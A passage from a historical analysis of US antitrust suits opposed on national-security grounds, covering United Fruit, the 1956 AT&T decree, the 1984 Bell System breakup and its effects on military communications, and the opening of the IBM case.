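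On 6 May 1953 United Fruit officials went to see John Moors Cabot, the Assistant Secretary of State for Latin America, about Guatemala, and soon turned to the antitrust case. Samuel Baggett, a vice president, said that people would suspect "something seriously wrong with an American company being sued by its own government". Nitze recorded in *Problems of American Oil Company Operating Abroad* that Aramco's executives had made much the same complaint to the Secretary of State about the oil investigation. The argument worked for United Fruit. Eisenhower, Dulles and Cabot pressed for a private settlement, and the Justice Department postponed its suit.

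In June 1954 a coup backed by the Central Intelligence Agency removed Árbenz. The administration then wanted to show Latin American governments and journalists at home that it did not work for United Fruit, and Dulles no longer objected to an antitrust suit against the company. The Justice Department filed it in July, within days of Árbenz's fall. O'Keefe found no other case in which the government used antitrust enforcement to serve an unrelated security aim, and even this one began as an ordinary monopoly investigation.

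The State Department soon changed its mind again. Robert Murphy, the Deputy Under Secretary, worried that the suit would discourage American investment in Guatemala, and the department asked for a quick consent decree covering only the company's worst conduct. The Justice Department refused, and its officials told the State Department that companies too often tried to escape antitrust cases by setting the government's diplomats against its lawyers. Loftus Becker, the State Department's legal adviser, conceded the point and said his department would stop intervening.

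United Fruit settled in 1958. O'Keefe calls the decree modest and close to what the State Department had wanted, while other accounts say it broke the company up. The decree's terms are more severe than O'Keefe's description suggests. United Fruit had to sell its stake in International Railways of Central America, which carried Guatemala's bananas to port, and create from its own assets a competitor able to import about nine million stems of bananas a year, roughly a third of its own trade. The Justice Department had won a structural remedy, which was much more than an order against the worst conduct.

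The decree set lenient deadlines, giving United Fruit until 1966 to propose a plan for the new competitor and until 1970 to carry it out. The company met the requirement in 1972, eighteen years after the government sued, by selling its Guatemalan banana business to Del Monte. By then a merger had made it part of United Brands. It lost a substantial division but remained one of the largest banana companies in the world. Its lead in the American market had already narrowed as its main rival, Standard Fruit, grew.

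The suit did not bring the damage in Guatemala that Baggett and Murphy had feared. Carlos Castillo Armas, who took power after the coup, gave back the land that Árbenz had taken, and United Fruit stayed until the sale to Del Monte. But Castillo Armas owed his position to Washington, so his government was unlikely to use the lawsuit against the company. Cuba did seize United Fruit's sugar plantations in 1960, but it was nationalising American property of every kind, including that of companies the Justice Department had never sued.

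## The suit to separate Western Electric from the Bell System, 1949 to 1956

The State Department had opposed the oil and banana suits largely because of how they would look abroad. The Defense Department led the opposition to the suit against AT&T because it was concerned about the company's work on American weapons. It first asked for a delay, as the War and Navy Departments had in 1942, and later argued against splitting the company at all.

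American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) headed the Bell System. It owned all or part of about two dozen local telephone companies. It also owned Western Electric, which made their equipment, and the long-distance network that connected them. AT&T and Western Electric each owned half of Bell Labs, the System's research arm. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that by 1956 the System employed 598,000 people and controlled 98 per cent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 per cent of its local ones. Western Electric made more than 90 per cent of American telecommunications equipment.

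On 14 January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T and Western Electric in a federal court in New Jersey for monopolising telephone equipment. It accused them of foreclosure, which means blocking rivals' access to customers. Bell's local companies bought from Western Electric under exclusive contracts, so an independent manufacturer had few other buyers. The government also alleged that Bell refused to license its patents to competitors, or did so only on restrictive terms.

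The government wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric, which would become three competing manufacturers. Western Electric would transfer its half of Bell Labs to AT&T, so the research would stay with the telephone network. The telephone companies would buy equipment by competitive bidding, and Bell would license its patents to everyone at reasonable royalties.

In its formal answer, AT&T denied the charges and argued that the 1932 dismissal of an earlier antitrust suit over patent licences barred the new one (Biunno 1981, *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*). The company made its security argument to cabinet officers instead.

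### Bell's work for the armed forces

During the Second World War, Bell Labs worked on about a thousand military projects, including radar, tank radios and machines for enciphering messages. In May 1949, four months after suing AT&T, the government asked the company to have Bell Labs run Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, for the Atomic Energy Commission. Truman (1949) wrote to AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, that Sandia was a "vital segment" of the atomic weapons programme and that the company could render "an exceptional service in the national interest". AT&T agreed and gave the job to a new subsidiary of Western Electric. The Justice Department was therefore asking a court to separate AT&T from the company whose subsidiary managed a nuclear weapons laboratory.

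The Bell System also built missiles and would soon receive a major contract for SAGE, a network of radars and computers for detecting Soviet bombers, according to the website History of Computer Communications. So the Defense Department did depend on Bell. But Bell received the Sandia and SAGE work after the suit was filed, and the officials who chose it evidently didn't see the threat of a breakup as a reason to go elsewhere.

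### The request for delay during the Korean War

On 28 February 1952 M.J. Kelly, the president of Bell Labs, asked Defense Secretary Robert Lovett to help persuade the Justice Department to suspend the suit until the Korean War ended. AT&T's lawyers made the same request to Attorney General J. Howard McGrath that day. They said preparing for trial was taking important executives away from defence projects. The government had accepted the same kind of argument in 1942. On 20 March Lovett wrote to McGrath to ask for an indefinite postponement.

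These details come from a House of Representatives inquiry later in the decade. Judge Harold Greene relied on its report when he reviewed the settlement that broke up the Bell System, in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (1982). The inquiry found that neither Lovett nor anyone else in his department had investigated whether a trial would slow the war effort, or whether the Bell employees doing defence work would have to prepare for the trial.

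Under the 1942 arrangement, which covered only the Second World War, a letter like Lovett's would have stopped the case unless the Attorney General appealed to the President. According to Greene, the Attorney General refused the request, and the Defense Department kept pressing for a postponement for the rest of 1952.

Other accounts disagree. Watzinger and colleagues write that Bell obtained a freeze in early 1952, and Laskai and Foster, in an essay on antitrust and national security, write that Truman delayed the suit. The court record may explain the disagreement. The court ordered the defendants to hand over documents in the autumn of 1951, and the next entry is from 27 April 1953, when the court gave them two more months to finish. Even if nobody formally suspended the suit, it hardly moved for about eighteen months, and Bell got much of the delay it had asked for.

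### The letter that AT&T drafted

When Dwight Eisenhower became President in January 1953, AT&T began trying to end the case. Its executives and lawyers met officials of the Defense and Justice Departments throughout the first half of the year. On 27 June the company's general counsel, T.B. Price, spoke to the new Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, at a judicial conference in White Sulphur Springs, West Virginia. By Price's account, Brownell wanted to "get rid of the case" and suggested that the company look for some practices it could give up "with no real injury" to its business.

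Price wrote his memorandum about the conversation in March 1954, eight months after it took place, and he was not a neutral witness. But he was writing for his own side and had little reason to invent a promise that the company would then rely on. The House subcommittee believed him and accused Brownell of partiality towards the defendants.

That summer the Defense Department asked AT&T to explain in writing why the Department should want the litigation to end. In early July the company supplied a memorandum written as if by the Department. A week later Defense Secretary Charles Wilson signed a letter that was identical except for two minor changes, and a messenger took it to Brownell.

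Wilson's letter urged Brownell to settle without separating Western Electric from AT&T. It predicted that a separation would "effectively disintegrate the coordinated organization" on which critical defence projects depended, and would be "contrary to the vital interests of the Nation". This integration claim suited AT&T much better than the old argument about distracted executives, because the Korean armistice came on 27 July 1953 and a plea for delay until the end of the war would have expired within weeks. The new argument would apply for as long as Bell had important defence contracts.

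The prediction could be right even though AT&T wrote the letter, since the company knew better than anyone how its laboratories and factories worked together. But AT&T had the most to lose from a separation, and the Defense Department had only about a week to check the memorandum before Wilson signed it. We can therefore learn from the letter what AT&T wanted Brownell to believe, but very little about what military engineers thought.

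It is also unclear how much the letter changed. Before Wilson wrote to him, Brownell had told Price that he wanted to be rid of the case, although the Defense Department's earlier lobbying may have influenced him. The Justice Department also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated telephone companies, whether AT&T had to divest Western Electric. The department told AT&T about the inquiry, and AT&T promptly contacted every commissioner. The FCC replied that it did not consider the divestiture essential.

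Stanley Barnes, who ran the Antitrust Division, gave a different reason for settling. He thought confining Bell to the regulated telephone business would be enough to prevent excessive prices and stop it from excluding other suppliers. The House subcommittee blamed the settlement on Brownell's lack of will and the Defense Department's lobbying. The security claim probably helped AT&T keep Western Electric, but Brownell did not need much persuading.

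### The decree of 1956

In June 1954 AT&T sent the Justice Department a list of concessions it could accept. The only major one was to license its patents at reasonable royalties. In December 1955 the Department replied that it was ready to consider a decree along those lines, and Judge Thomas Meaney approved the resulting decree on 24 January 1956.

The transcript of Meaney's hearing is six pages long. His only substantive question was whether licensees would receive a general explanation of Bell's know-how as well as its drawings and specifications. The government's lawyer said yes. AT&T understood its obligation differently, but its lawyers did not correct his answer.

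Iardella (1964), in *Western Electric and the Bell System*, a handbook that the company published for its managers, reprints the decree. Its main terms were:

- AT&T kept Western Electric, and the two companies kept their joint ownership of Bell Labs.
- AT&T could provide only communications services whose charges were subject to public regulation. Western Electric could make only the types of equipment that Bell companies used.
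- Bell had to license all the patents it had received before the decree, free of royalties, to almost anyone who applied. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already exchanged licences with Bell, got the patents free only if they gave Bell their own on the same terms.
- Bell had to license its later patents at reasonable royalties.
- American licensees could buy the manufacturing drawings and specifications for Bell's equipment, subject to any limits that the government set for reasons of national security.

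The decree imposed almost entirely conduct remedies. The trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting reported one small divestiture. Western Electric had to sell Westrex, a subsidiary that specialised in sound recording equipment for films and had sales of $16 million in 1955. On patents, the government got more than it had asked for. Both the 1949 complaint and AT&T's own offer had proposed reasonable royalties, but the decree made the existing patents royalty-free.

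The decree also exempted work for the United States government from the limits on Bell's business. Western Electric could go on building missiles and managing Sandia, although neither had much to do with telephones. Bausch & Lomb had obtained a similar exemption for military optics in 1940. The exemption shows that the Justice Department could write an order that allowed defence contracts to continue. It does not answer Wilson's claim that the work depended on keeping the organisation together, because an exemption would not have kept it together in a breakup.

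The restriction to regulated communications kept AT&T out of the computer business. AT&T's managers did not think they had given up much, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*.

### The congressional inquiry

Antitrust officials called the decree a "major victory". In 1957 the antitrust subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee, under Emanuel Celler, a Democrat from New York, began to investigate whether it served the public interest.

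The Justice Department refused to hand over its files on the negotiations or to answer specific questions, so the subcommittee reconstructed them from the papers of AT&T, Western Electric, the FCC and the Defense Department. The Defense Department gave AT&T the same material that it gave Congress, including internal memoranda, one day after the company asked for it orally. This is how the public learned who wrote Wilson's letter, about five years after he signed it.

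In its January 1959 report, the subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit". Western Electric was still the exclusive supplier to the Bell System, so the monopoly the government had sued over would continue. Celler also told AT&T's lawyer that the company's silence at Meaney's hearing was "very much akin to deception".

The decree stayed in force, but the episode damaged the Antitrust Division's reputation. Members of Congress cited it in 1974 while debating the bill that introduced Tunney Act review. The decree had not changed Bell's structure, which contributed to the Justice Department's decision to sue again that year. That suit eventually broke up the Bell System.

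### Whether the prediction came true

Wilson's prediction was never tested, because AT&T kept Western Electric throughout the Cold War. AT&T gave up the local telephone companies in 1984 but did not spin off its manufacturing business until 1996, long after the projects Wilson had in mind had ended.

AT&T continued to run Sandia until 1993, which shows that an integrated company could do the work but not that a separate Western Electric would have failed. Aircraft companies built missiles without owning a telephone network, and the 1949 plan would have left Bell Labs whole under AT&T. The argument for integration is more plausible for a project such as SAGE, which needed new equipment and a national communications network at the same time. Even there, AT&T would have kept the network and Bell Labs, and it is unclear how much worse they would have worked with a manufacturer AT&T did not own.

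### What the patent licences did

The licensing term did take effect, and economists have measured some of its results. Watzinger and colleagues studied the 7,820 patents that the decree made available, 1.3 per cent of all unexpired American patents. About 42 per cent related mainly to Bell's own industry. The other 58 per cent belonged to industries where Bell was not active, and Bell held them because of its war work and its commitment to basic science.

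To measure later invention, the economists counted how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's. An inventor who builds on an earlier patent has to cite it even if the licence is free, so citations give a count of follow-on inventions. The count is rough because patent examiners add some of the citations.

Nobody can observe what would have happened to Bell's patents without the decree, so the economists compared them with similar patents that the decree did not affect. For each Bell patent published before the 1949 suit, they looked for patents from other owners with the same publication year, the same technology class and the same number of earlier citations. They found matches for 4,533 of the 4,731 Bell patents, with 70,180 patents in the comparison group. By using only patents from before the suit, they avoided the risk that Bell had changed what it patented because of the case.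 They then estimated this equation:

citations(i, t) = α + β(t) × Bell(i) + year effect(t) + error(i, t)

Here i is a patent and t is a year. Bell(i) equals 1 for a Bell patent and 0 for a comparison patent, so β(t) is the number of extra citations the average Bell patent received in year t. From 1949 to 1954, β(t) was close to zero, which supports the assumption that citations to the two groups would have continued to move together without the decree. β(t) rose in 1955, the year after AT&T offered to license its patents, and returned to about zero in 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired.

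Other companies' citations of Bell's patents rose by 17 per cent, or about 1,000, in the first five years after the decree. Citations by start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32 per cent, and those by large, old companies by about 6 per cent. A likely reason for the difference is that small firms had found it harder to negotiate licences with Bell. Bell built less on its own patents after the decree, but the increase among other companies was larger than this decline.

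The suit may have helped the armed forces too. Looking back about half a century later, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore called it one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry, because Bell responded by licensing the transistor liberally. A case study by Watzinger and colleagues also found that the suit made the technology spread faster. Texas Instruments, one of the early licensees, later made chips for American missiles. Military orders also did a great deal to build the chip industry, so the suit was only partly responsible for its growth.

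The economists found no increase in follow-on invention in telecommunications equipment, the industry the government had sued over. Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect other manufacturers' telephones, so rivals could now use Bell's inventions for free but had almost nobody to sell to. The published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), reached the same conclusion about where the gains occurred.

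The economists conclude that compulsory licensing without a structural remedy does not end foreclosure. This supports the House subcommittee's criticism and counts against Barnes's expectation that regulation would let other suppliers in. But because no divestiture took place, the study has no evidence on how well one would have worked or what separation would have done to Bell Labs, which Western Electric half owned. The main results concern inventions that Bell patented before the suit, and a laboratory without its manufacturing partner might have produced fewer new ones.

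## The breakup of the Bell System, 1974 to 1984

The Justice Department's next suit against AT&T led to the only large breakup that the American government has carried out over the Defense Department's objection. The Defense Department had predicted in some detail what would go wrong. AT&T gave up its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984, and the armed forces then had to rely on the divided network, so we can compare the predictions with what happened.

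### The suit

Kauper (2009), in *The AT&T Case*, traces the suit to two investigations that he oversaw as head of the Antitrust Division. One examined how AT&T pressed its local companies to buy only from Western Electric and resisted letting customers attach other makers' telephones to its lines. The other examined how AT&T obstructed MCI, a young company that carried long-distance calls by microwave radio, from connecting to Bell's local lines. MCI needed those lines to reach homes and offices. FCC officials told the Division that AT&T was "unregulatable" and that only its own employees fully understood it.

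On 20 November 1974 AT&T's lawyers met Attorney General William Saxbe for the hearing Kauper had promised them before any final decision. They began by asking about his state of mind, and he replied, "I intend to file an action against you." The Justice Department filed that afternoon, earlier than the Antitrust Division had planned. It asked the court to separate AT&T's long-distance business, Western Electric and the local telephone companies.

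Disputes over jurisdiction and documents took up most of the next six years. The trial began before Judge Harold Greene in Washington on 15 January 1981, five days before Ronald Reagan became President.

### Why the Pentagon depended on the network

AT&T's network made up about 80 per cent of American telecommunications, and the armed forces used it for office calls as well as for warnings and orders to the nuclear forces. *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling, 1983), a study by an Army signals officer, describes the company as almost everybody's manager, engineer and repairer. AT&T designed a circuit, installed both ends and the line between them, and found the fault when it failed, an arrangement that communications officers called end-to-end management. *Improved Methods to Obtain Communications Service from Commercial Vendors* (Logan, 1987), a report by an Air Force major, says a base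 could order a new long-distance circuit and have it working in about 30 days.

AT&T had also built parts of the network to survive a nuclear war. In the 1950s it buried cables deeper than normal and put equipment on shock mounts in underground sites with their own air, water and power. Regulators let AT&T recover the cost through customers' telephone bills. As Logan points out, the Defense Department got a hardened system without spending its own budget. The Department therefore had a financial reason as well as a military one to want the Bell System left alone.

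The suit came to trial as the government was demanding more of the network. In July 1980 President Carter had adopted a nuclear strategy that required communications to survive a prolonged exchange of weapons. President Reagan went further in October 1981, saying the system for commanding the nuclear forces "must be foolproof". His administration planned to spend $18 billion over five years to make it so.

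### Weinberger's objection

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's Defense Secretary, heard early in 1981 that the Justice Department and AT&T were close to a settlement. On 21 February he wrote to Attorney General William French Smith that much of the country's ability to command its strategic weapons depended on the AT&T network, and that no other network could provide the necessary services. He recommended "very strongly" that Justice not accept any divestiture that would disrupt facilities essential to command and control.

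Smith could not act on the letter, because he and his deputy had withdrawn from the case over past ties to AT&T. A lawyer at the Defense Communications Agency, which managed the military's long-distance communications, remembered "a void, almost a vacuum" between the two departments in the following weeks. Weinberger then told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he had urged Smith to dismiss the suit because it was essential to keep "this one communications network" together. On 8 April Weinberger's deputy, Frank Carlucci, made the request in writing and predicted "severe problems" if the government broke up the network.

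Like Charles Wilson's letter of 1953, this was an integration claim, but Weinberger was worried about the telephone network itself rather than weapons projects at Bell Labs and Western Electric. His claim was stronger on its face, because a call from a base in Nebraska to one in Virginia has to cross local lines at both ends and long-distance lines in between, and someone has to make them work together.

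### Baldrige, Baxter and Reagan

Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige opposed the suit for other reasons. The Senate was rewriting telecommunications law, and he thought Congress, not a court, should set the policy. According to the Federal Judicial Center, his officials also believed that the country needed an intact AT&T to reduce its trade deficit while Japan's telecommunications industry was flourishing.

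Baldrige's officials were partly right about imports, which rose once the local companies could choose their own suppliers. But the FCC had already let customers buy their own telephones, many of them foreign-made, so imports would probably have risen even without a breakup. The settlement also left AT&T with its factories and laboratories, the parts that would have competed with Japan. AT&T still failed in the computer business and spun off its manufacturing arm in 1996.

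According to the Federal Judicial Center, the Defense and Commerce Departments sat on a task force that urged Reagan to end the suit against AT&T. The Justice Department was not a member. Reagan could have ordered an end to the suit, as he later did with the airline investigation of 1984, but he left the decision to William Baxter, the new head of the Antitrust Division.

Baxter, a Stanford law professor, thought AT&T would have an incentive to abuse its local telephone monopoly as long as it also owned competitive businesses, and that regulators could not police this indefinitely. Regulators set the rates for local service, which gave AT&T a steady income. AT&T could charge some of the costs of its competitive businesses, such as equipment, to the local monopoly, so that telephone customers paid them. It could also use its control of the local lines to hold back rivals such as MCI. In April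 1981 AT&T's general counsel, Howard Trienens, asked Baxter on what terms the government would settle. In Baxter, Brown and colleagues' *Questions and Answers with the Three Major Figures of Divestiture*, Baxter recalled that Trienens laughed when he replied "spin off all the local operating companies".

Reporters asked Baxter about the Pentagon on 9 April, the day after Carlucci's letter. "I do not intend to fold up my tent and go away", he said. He admitted that he had not known about Weinberger's February letter. The next day he issued a more careful statement, promising to take the Defense Department's concerns fully into account in any divestiture order. He thought the government could have both a competitive industry and a sound military network.

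The Federal Judicial Center writes that Smith backed Baxter mainly because other departments had intruded on the Justice Department's territory. Although Smith had withdrawn from the case, he could defend his department's independence without taking a view on AT&T. Reagan's reasons are less clear. AT&T's chairman, Charles Brown, concluded that Baxter was the only official who "could sign an agreement and make it stick".

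### The study known as D-1-141

On 30 June 1981 the Defense Communications Agency finished a study of what a breakup would do, which became known by its exhibit number, D-1-141. The Department argued in it that the government could rely on the Bell System because Bell was a regulated monopoly that planned, built and repaired the whole network. It made three main predictions:

- Separate companies would have little incentive to plan the network together, and joint planning would eventually become "virtually non-existent".
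- The government's ability to get a quick response in emergencies would suffer severely, and no contracts could make up for the loss.
- The country's ability to rely on the network would suffer a "serious short-term effect, and a lethal long-term effect".

The Defense Department had written the study for the Justice Department, and said in it that Justice would probably accept the document but not use it. When AT&T presented its defence that August, its lawyers surprised the court by offering the study as evidence. Greene had already ruled that the plaintiff was the whole United States government, and under the rules of evidence a party's own statements can be used against it. If the study counted as a statement by the government, AT&T could use the Defense Department's opinion to rebut the Justice Department's case.

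Greene asked whether AT&T had in effect written the study itself, and answered on 20 August in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co* (1981). He found that AT&T's employees had not drafted it, but that the Defense Department had asked for their help. They attended at least three meetings, supplied a box of materials and gave their opinions on the likely effects of various kinds of breakup. Parts of the finished study closely resembled their contributions, and they were well satisfied with it when the Department let them review it.

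The study's technical parts relied almost entirely on AT&T. Greene found that nobody at the Defense Communications Agency seemed able to verify the data, and that nobody higher up had made a substantial effort to do so. The study had still gone to Weinberger and then to the President.

Greene would have excluded the study if it had been entirely AT&T's work, because a document that one side produces is hardly an admission by the other. But most of it consisted of opinions that the Defense Department had held since at least 1956, and he concluded that the Department would have expressed them even without AT&T's help. He therefore admitted the study but gave it less weight than an independent one. He found that AT&T had done nothing wrong by answering a request for help, but he would not clear the agency's general counsel and some of the counsel's staff.

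The ruling is fair to both sides. In 1953 AT&T had given the Defense Department a letter to sign, whereas in 1981 it supplied the facts for a view the Department already held. Greene acknowledged that the facts might be correct. But the Department depended so heavily on AT&T that it had no engineers who could check them, so the study was better evidence of the Department's dependence than of what a breakup would do. Logan adds that AT&T employees also helped write the letters from Weinberger and Carlucci, although he gives no details.

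### The settlement and the single point of contact

On 11 September 1981 Greene refused to dismiss the case. He wrote that the government's evidence showed the Bell System had broken the antitrust laws "in a number of ways over a lengthy period of time". AT&T could still answer that evidence, but its executives now feared losing Western Electric and Bell Labs. Brown later called giving up the local companies the "least worst" of his choices. He and Baxter announced a settlement on 8 January 1982, the day the government also dropped its long-running suit against IBM.

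AT&T agreed to divest its 22 local companies, which held about three quarters of its assets. It kept the long-distance network, Western Electric and Bell Labs, and the settlement lifted the 1956 limits on its business. The local companies had to give every long-distance carrier the same quality of connection that AT&T received.

This remedy separated local from long-distance service, which the Defense Department had said the government must not do, so Weinberger's claim did not prevail on the main question. It probably was not why AT&T kept Western Electric and Bell Labs either, because Baxter had sought only the divestiture of the local companies since April 1981.

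The claim did influence the details of the proposed decree, which required the local companies to provide, through a central organisation, a "single point of contact" to coordinate them for national security and emergencies. They could also share a central engineering staff. But the decree did not define an emergency or give the contact point a budget, staff or authority.

The Justice Department had hoped to avoid Tunney Act review, but Greene insisted on it and received more than 600 comments. The Defense Department submitted its comments on 20 April 1982. It now reluctantly accepted the settlement, and its predictions were more practical than those it had made in 1981. It warned that installing, rerouting and repairing lines would take longer without one company in charge of a circuit from end to end, and that technical standards might diverge. It also said the government would have to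 hire people and spend money on work that AT&T had always done.

The Justice Department's 142-page response to the public comments devoted about a third of a page to the Defense Department. The Justice Department declined to answer, saying that the Defense Department was part of the plaintiff, but promised to work with it when the time came to carry out the decree.

Greene was more receptive. In his opinion of August 1982 he called three of the Department's points "legitimate subjects of concern": the resources the companies would commit to the contact point, who would pay for it, and whether it could order the companies to cooperate in an emergency. He said he would look at all three when AT&T submitted its reorganisation plan. He also recounted how AT&T and the Defense Department had worked together in the 1950s to end the earlier suit, and because of that history he would not leave enforcement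 to the executive branch alone. Bolling, who sympathised with the Pentagon, thought Weinberger's predecessors had "neutralized" his efforts to have the suit dropped.

### Industry and government coordinate

The breakup took effect on 1 January 1984, when the 22 local companies were grouped into seven regional ones. The regional companies jointly owned a new research company, Bell Communications Research, which also served as their single point of contact for national security and emergency preparedness.

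The government added two bodies that the decree did not require. In September 1982, Reagan created a committee of senior executives from about 30 telecommunications companies to advise him on emergency communications. An executive order of 3 April 1984 strengthened the National Communications System, the office that coordinated federal agencies' networks, and required it to set up a National Coordinating Center with industry. *Learning to Live With Divestiture* (Rudigier, 1985), an essay for the Army War College, describes the order as an answer to the loss of the network's single manager.

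Representatives of AT&T, MCI, GTE, Bell Communications Research and eight other industry members joined the Center, as did officials from the government's main users of telecommunications. Each industry representative had a computer terminal linked to his own company's operating centre. The Center stepped in only when an agency could not get emergency service in the ordinary way. According to Rudigier, it helped in more than 40 cases in its first year, and it wrote and rehearsed plans for disasters such as an earthquake in California.

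Competitors now had to settle such matters, which AT&T's engineers had once settled within one company, and Rudigier notes that they had to be sensitive to antitrust law in doing so. The Justice Department, which had brought the suit, had its own representative at the Center, and the government had in effect replaced an integrated company with supervised coordination among competitors.

This largely refuted the prediction that joint planning would disappear. The companies planned together because the government gave them a forum and a reason to attend. The Department was probably right that competition alone would not have been enough, but it was wrong that nothing could replace the Bell System's incentives. *When the lines go down* (Bodson and Harris, 1992) described a web of emergency plans that ran from local providers up to the national level.

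Technical standards also remained adequate after the breakup. Before 1984 any company that wanted to connect to Bell had to follow Bell's engineering practices, and Rudigier worried that nobody would set standards afterwards. In 1989 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science and engineering, examined synchronisation, a demanding case because digital switches lose data unless they keep closely matched time. The committee found that the public networks' synchronisation already exceeded what national security required. It was more concerned about large private networks, many of which could not work fully with the public ones.

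### Delays and costs

The practical predictions of April 1982 proved more accurate. Rudigier reported in 1985 that the Defense Department's lead time for ordering long-distance service had risen from 30 days to 160. Logan wrote in 1987 that installation took up to 120 days. The delays may have been easing by then, but the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing.

The reason was much as the Department had said. One circuit might now involve three companies, a local one at each end and a long-distance carrier in the middle. When a line failed, each company could blame another, and nobody had the authority to tell all of them to fix it. The Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers and land-based nuclear missiles, had the same problem. Paulson's master's thesis, *The Impact of the AT&T Divestiture on the Strategic Air Command*, reports confusion, longer lead times and higher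 costs.

Logan says that the cost of some services rose by as much as 800 per cent. Before the breakup, AT&T had done urgent military work at the standard rate and spread the expense over all its customers. Once it had competitors, it charged the Pentagon for the extra work. The Department had warned correctly that it would need more money, but part of the increase was an expense that ordinary telephone customers had previously paid.

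Some of the trouble came from an FCC decision called Computer II, not from the antitrust suit. The decision required AT&T to sell new customer equipment through a separate subsidiary from January 1983, so a year before the breakup military users already had to deal with more than one supplier. In June 1983 the director of the Defense Communications Agency wrote that they were having an "extremely difficult time getting their requirements met", and listed late deliveries, slower technicians and confusion over who installed what.

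The Pentagon was also unprepared to be an ordinary customer. Thumser (1987), in the Air Force report *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Revisions for Telecommunications*, lists the jobs that the service now had to do with few people: working out what it needed, finding technical experts, running competitions and enforcing contracts. Civilian agencies had the same difficulty. In June 1984 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *GSA's Telecommunications Procurement Program Requires Comprehensive Planning and Management* (GAO 1984) that the government's central purchasing agency had not yet adjusted. These problems should shrink as buyers learn, unlike the "lethal" long-term decline that the Department had forecast.

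The worst delays probably fell on routine defence service, not on the links to the strategic forces that Weinberger had written about. Logan notes that the National Communications System had special procedures for critical command circuits, and that these did not cover everyday orders. Weinberger's claim about nuclear command was therefore never tested without safeguards.

### Outages

A National Research Council committee carried out the most important official review of the network after the breakup, at the request of the National Communications System. In 1989 the committee concluded that the public networks were becoming more vulnerable. It cited three major failures of switching centres, a large cable cut and several widely reported intrusions by hackers, all in the previous year.

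At first sight this confirms the Pentagon's warning, but the committee's explanation was different. It named several causes:

- Optical fibre and digital switching sent far more traffic through fewer cables and buildings, so one accident did more damage.
- Competition gave companies less reason to pay for spare capacity.
- Regulators were opening parts of the network's software to customers, and so potentially to intruders.
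- Most customers did not want to pay for a network that could survive a national emergency.

None of these was the loss of a single manager. The point about spare capacity comes closest to the Department's case, since a regulated monopoly could charge its customers for extra cables more easily than a competitor could. But MCI and others had been competing in long distance since the 1970s, and appeal courts had ruled in their favour before the trial began. Some of that competitive pressure would have come without the breakup, as would fibre and digital switches.

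The largest failures fit this explanation. In May 1988 a fire in a switching centre at Hinsdale, near Chicago, cut off tens of thousands of customers, and full service took about a month to restore. In January 1990 a software error spread through AT&T's long-distance switches, and for about nine hours roughly half the calls on its network failed. In September 1991 a power failure at an AT&T centre in Manhattan disrupted air traffic control and closed New York's airports. Each failure began inside a single company's network, and two of the three were in AT&T's long-distance system, which the breakup had left whole.

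The Bell System also had bad fires. One in Manhattan in 1975 cut off about 170,000 telephones, and Bell restored them in about three weeks using staff and equipment from across the System. Recovery took longer at Hinsdale, a smaller office, which gives some support to the claim that integration helped with repairs. But this is only one pair of accidents, and the damage and equipment were different.

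Competition gave callers backup routes, a benefit the Department had not stressed in 1981. During the 1990 failure, callers who knew the right code could dial through MCI or another carrier. Rudigier had foreseen this in 1985, when he wrote that more carriers meant more paths for a message, as long as the networks could work together. He also warned that a government that insisted on competition would have to pay for survivability itself.

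### Emergencies and war

No enemy attacked the American telephone network with nuclear weapons, so the case that worried Weinberger most never arose. The Gulf War of 1991 was a limited test, because the deployed forces relied heavily on satellites and on equipment they brought with them.

The attack of 11 September 2001 tested whether separate companies could restore service in an emergency. It badly damaged a switching centre beside the World Trade Center that served much of lower Manhattan. The building belonged to Verizon, which had grown out of two of the seven regional companies. Verizon and its competitors restored enough service for the New York Stock Exchange to reopen six days after the attack, and the National Coordinating Center helped organise the work. Emergency officials could also use a priority calling service, which the National Communications System had introduced in the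 1990s. A National Research Council committee had recommended such a service in 1989 because ordinary overloads would block officials' calls along with everyone else's.

These arrangements make the good performance hard to interpret. If the companies would have cooperated anyway, the Department's fears about emergencies were exaggerated. If they cooperated because of the Center and the priority service, the Department was right about the danger, and the government removed it at a cost. The forty-odd cases in the Center's first year suggest that at least some of the danger was real. Either way, the Department was wrong to say in 1981 that only keeping the Bell System whole would work.

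By the late 1990s commercial channels carried most military communications, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. This is also evidence that the Pentagon came to consider the divided network usable. It could otherwise have built more of its own lines, although that would have been very expensive.

The Pentagon also stopped wanting a single supplier. In April 1982, the same month it told the government how much it needed one manager, it had awarded AT&T a contract for a long-distance military network. By 1996 the agency in charge of military communications was planning to replace that network and split the work among several companies. AT&T protested and asked the government to allow a single, integrated bid. Nextgov's *DISA fires back at AT&T* (1996) detailed the agency's response, which listed complaints about the old contract and said the agency had chosen to use several suppliers to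 avoid another inflexible long-term deal. Nextgov's *DOD overspends on phone bills* (1996) reported that auditors had found the Pentagon could save more than $3.5 million a month by moving its voice calls to a cheaper government-wide contract, also with AT&T. The General Accounting Office rejected AT&T's protest, according to *GAO confirms DISA's right to choose procurement path* (1996), and the Pentagon went ahead with its plan.

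## IBM and the argument from Japanese competition, 1969 to 1982

On 8 January 1982, the day he announced the Bell System settlement, William Baxter also dropped the government's thirteen-year-old suit against IBM, which could have broken up what was then the world's largest computer company. During those years Japanese computer makers had become serious rivals, which gave IBM's defenders the argument that only a company of its size could hold them off. There is far less evidence of this argument than of the Pentagon's support for AT&T, which is documented in signed letters and sworn testimony, and none of it shows that the argument affected the outcome.

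### The suit

Attorney General Ramsey Clark signed the complaint against IBM on 17 January 1969, the last working day of the Johnson administration. The government estimated that IBM took about 70 per cent of the revenue from general-purpose computers. These were mainframes, large machines that served a whole company or agency, and even IBM's cheapest cost more than $100,000. IBM sold the machine, programs and support for a single price.

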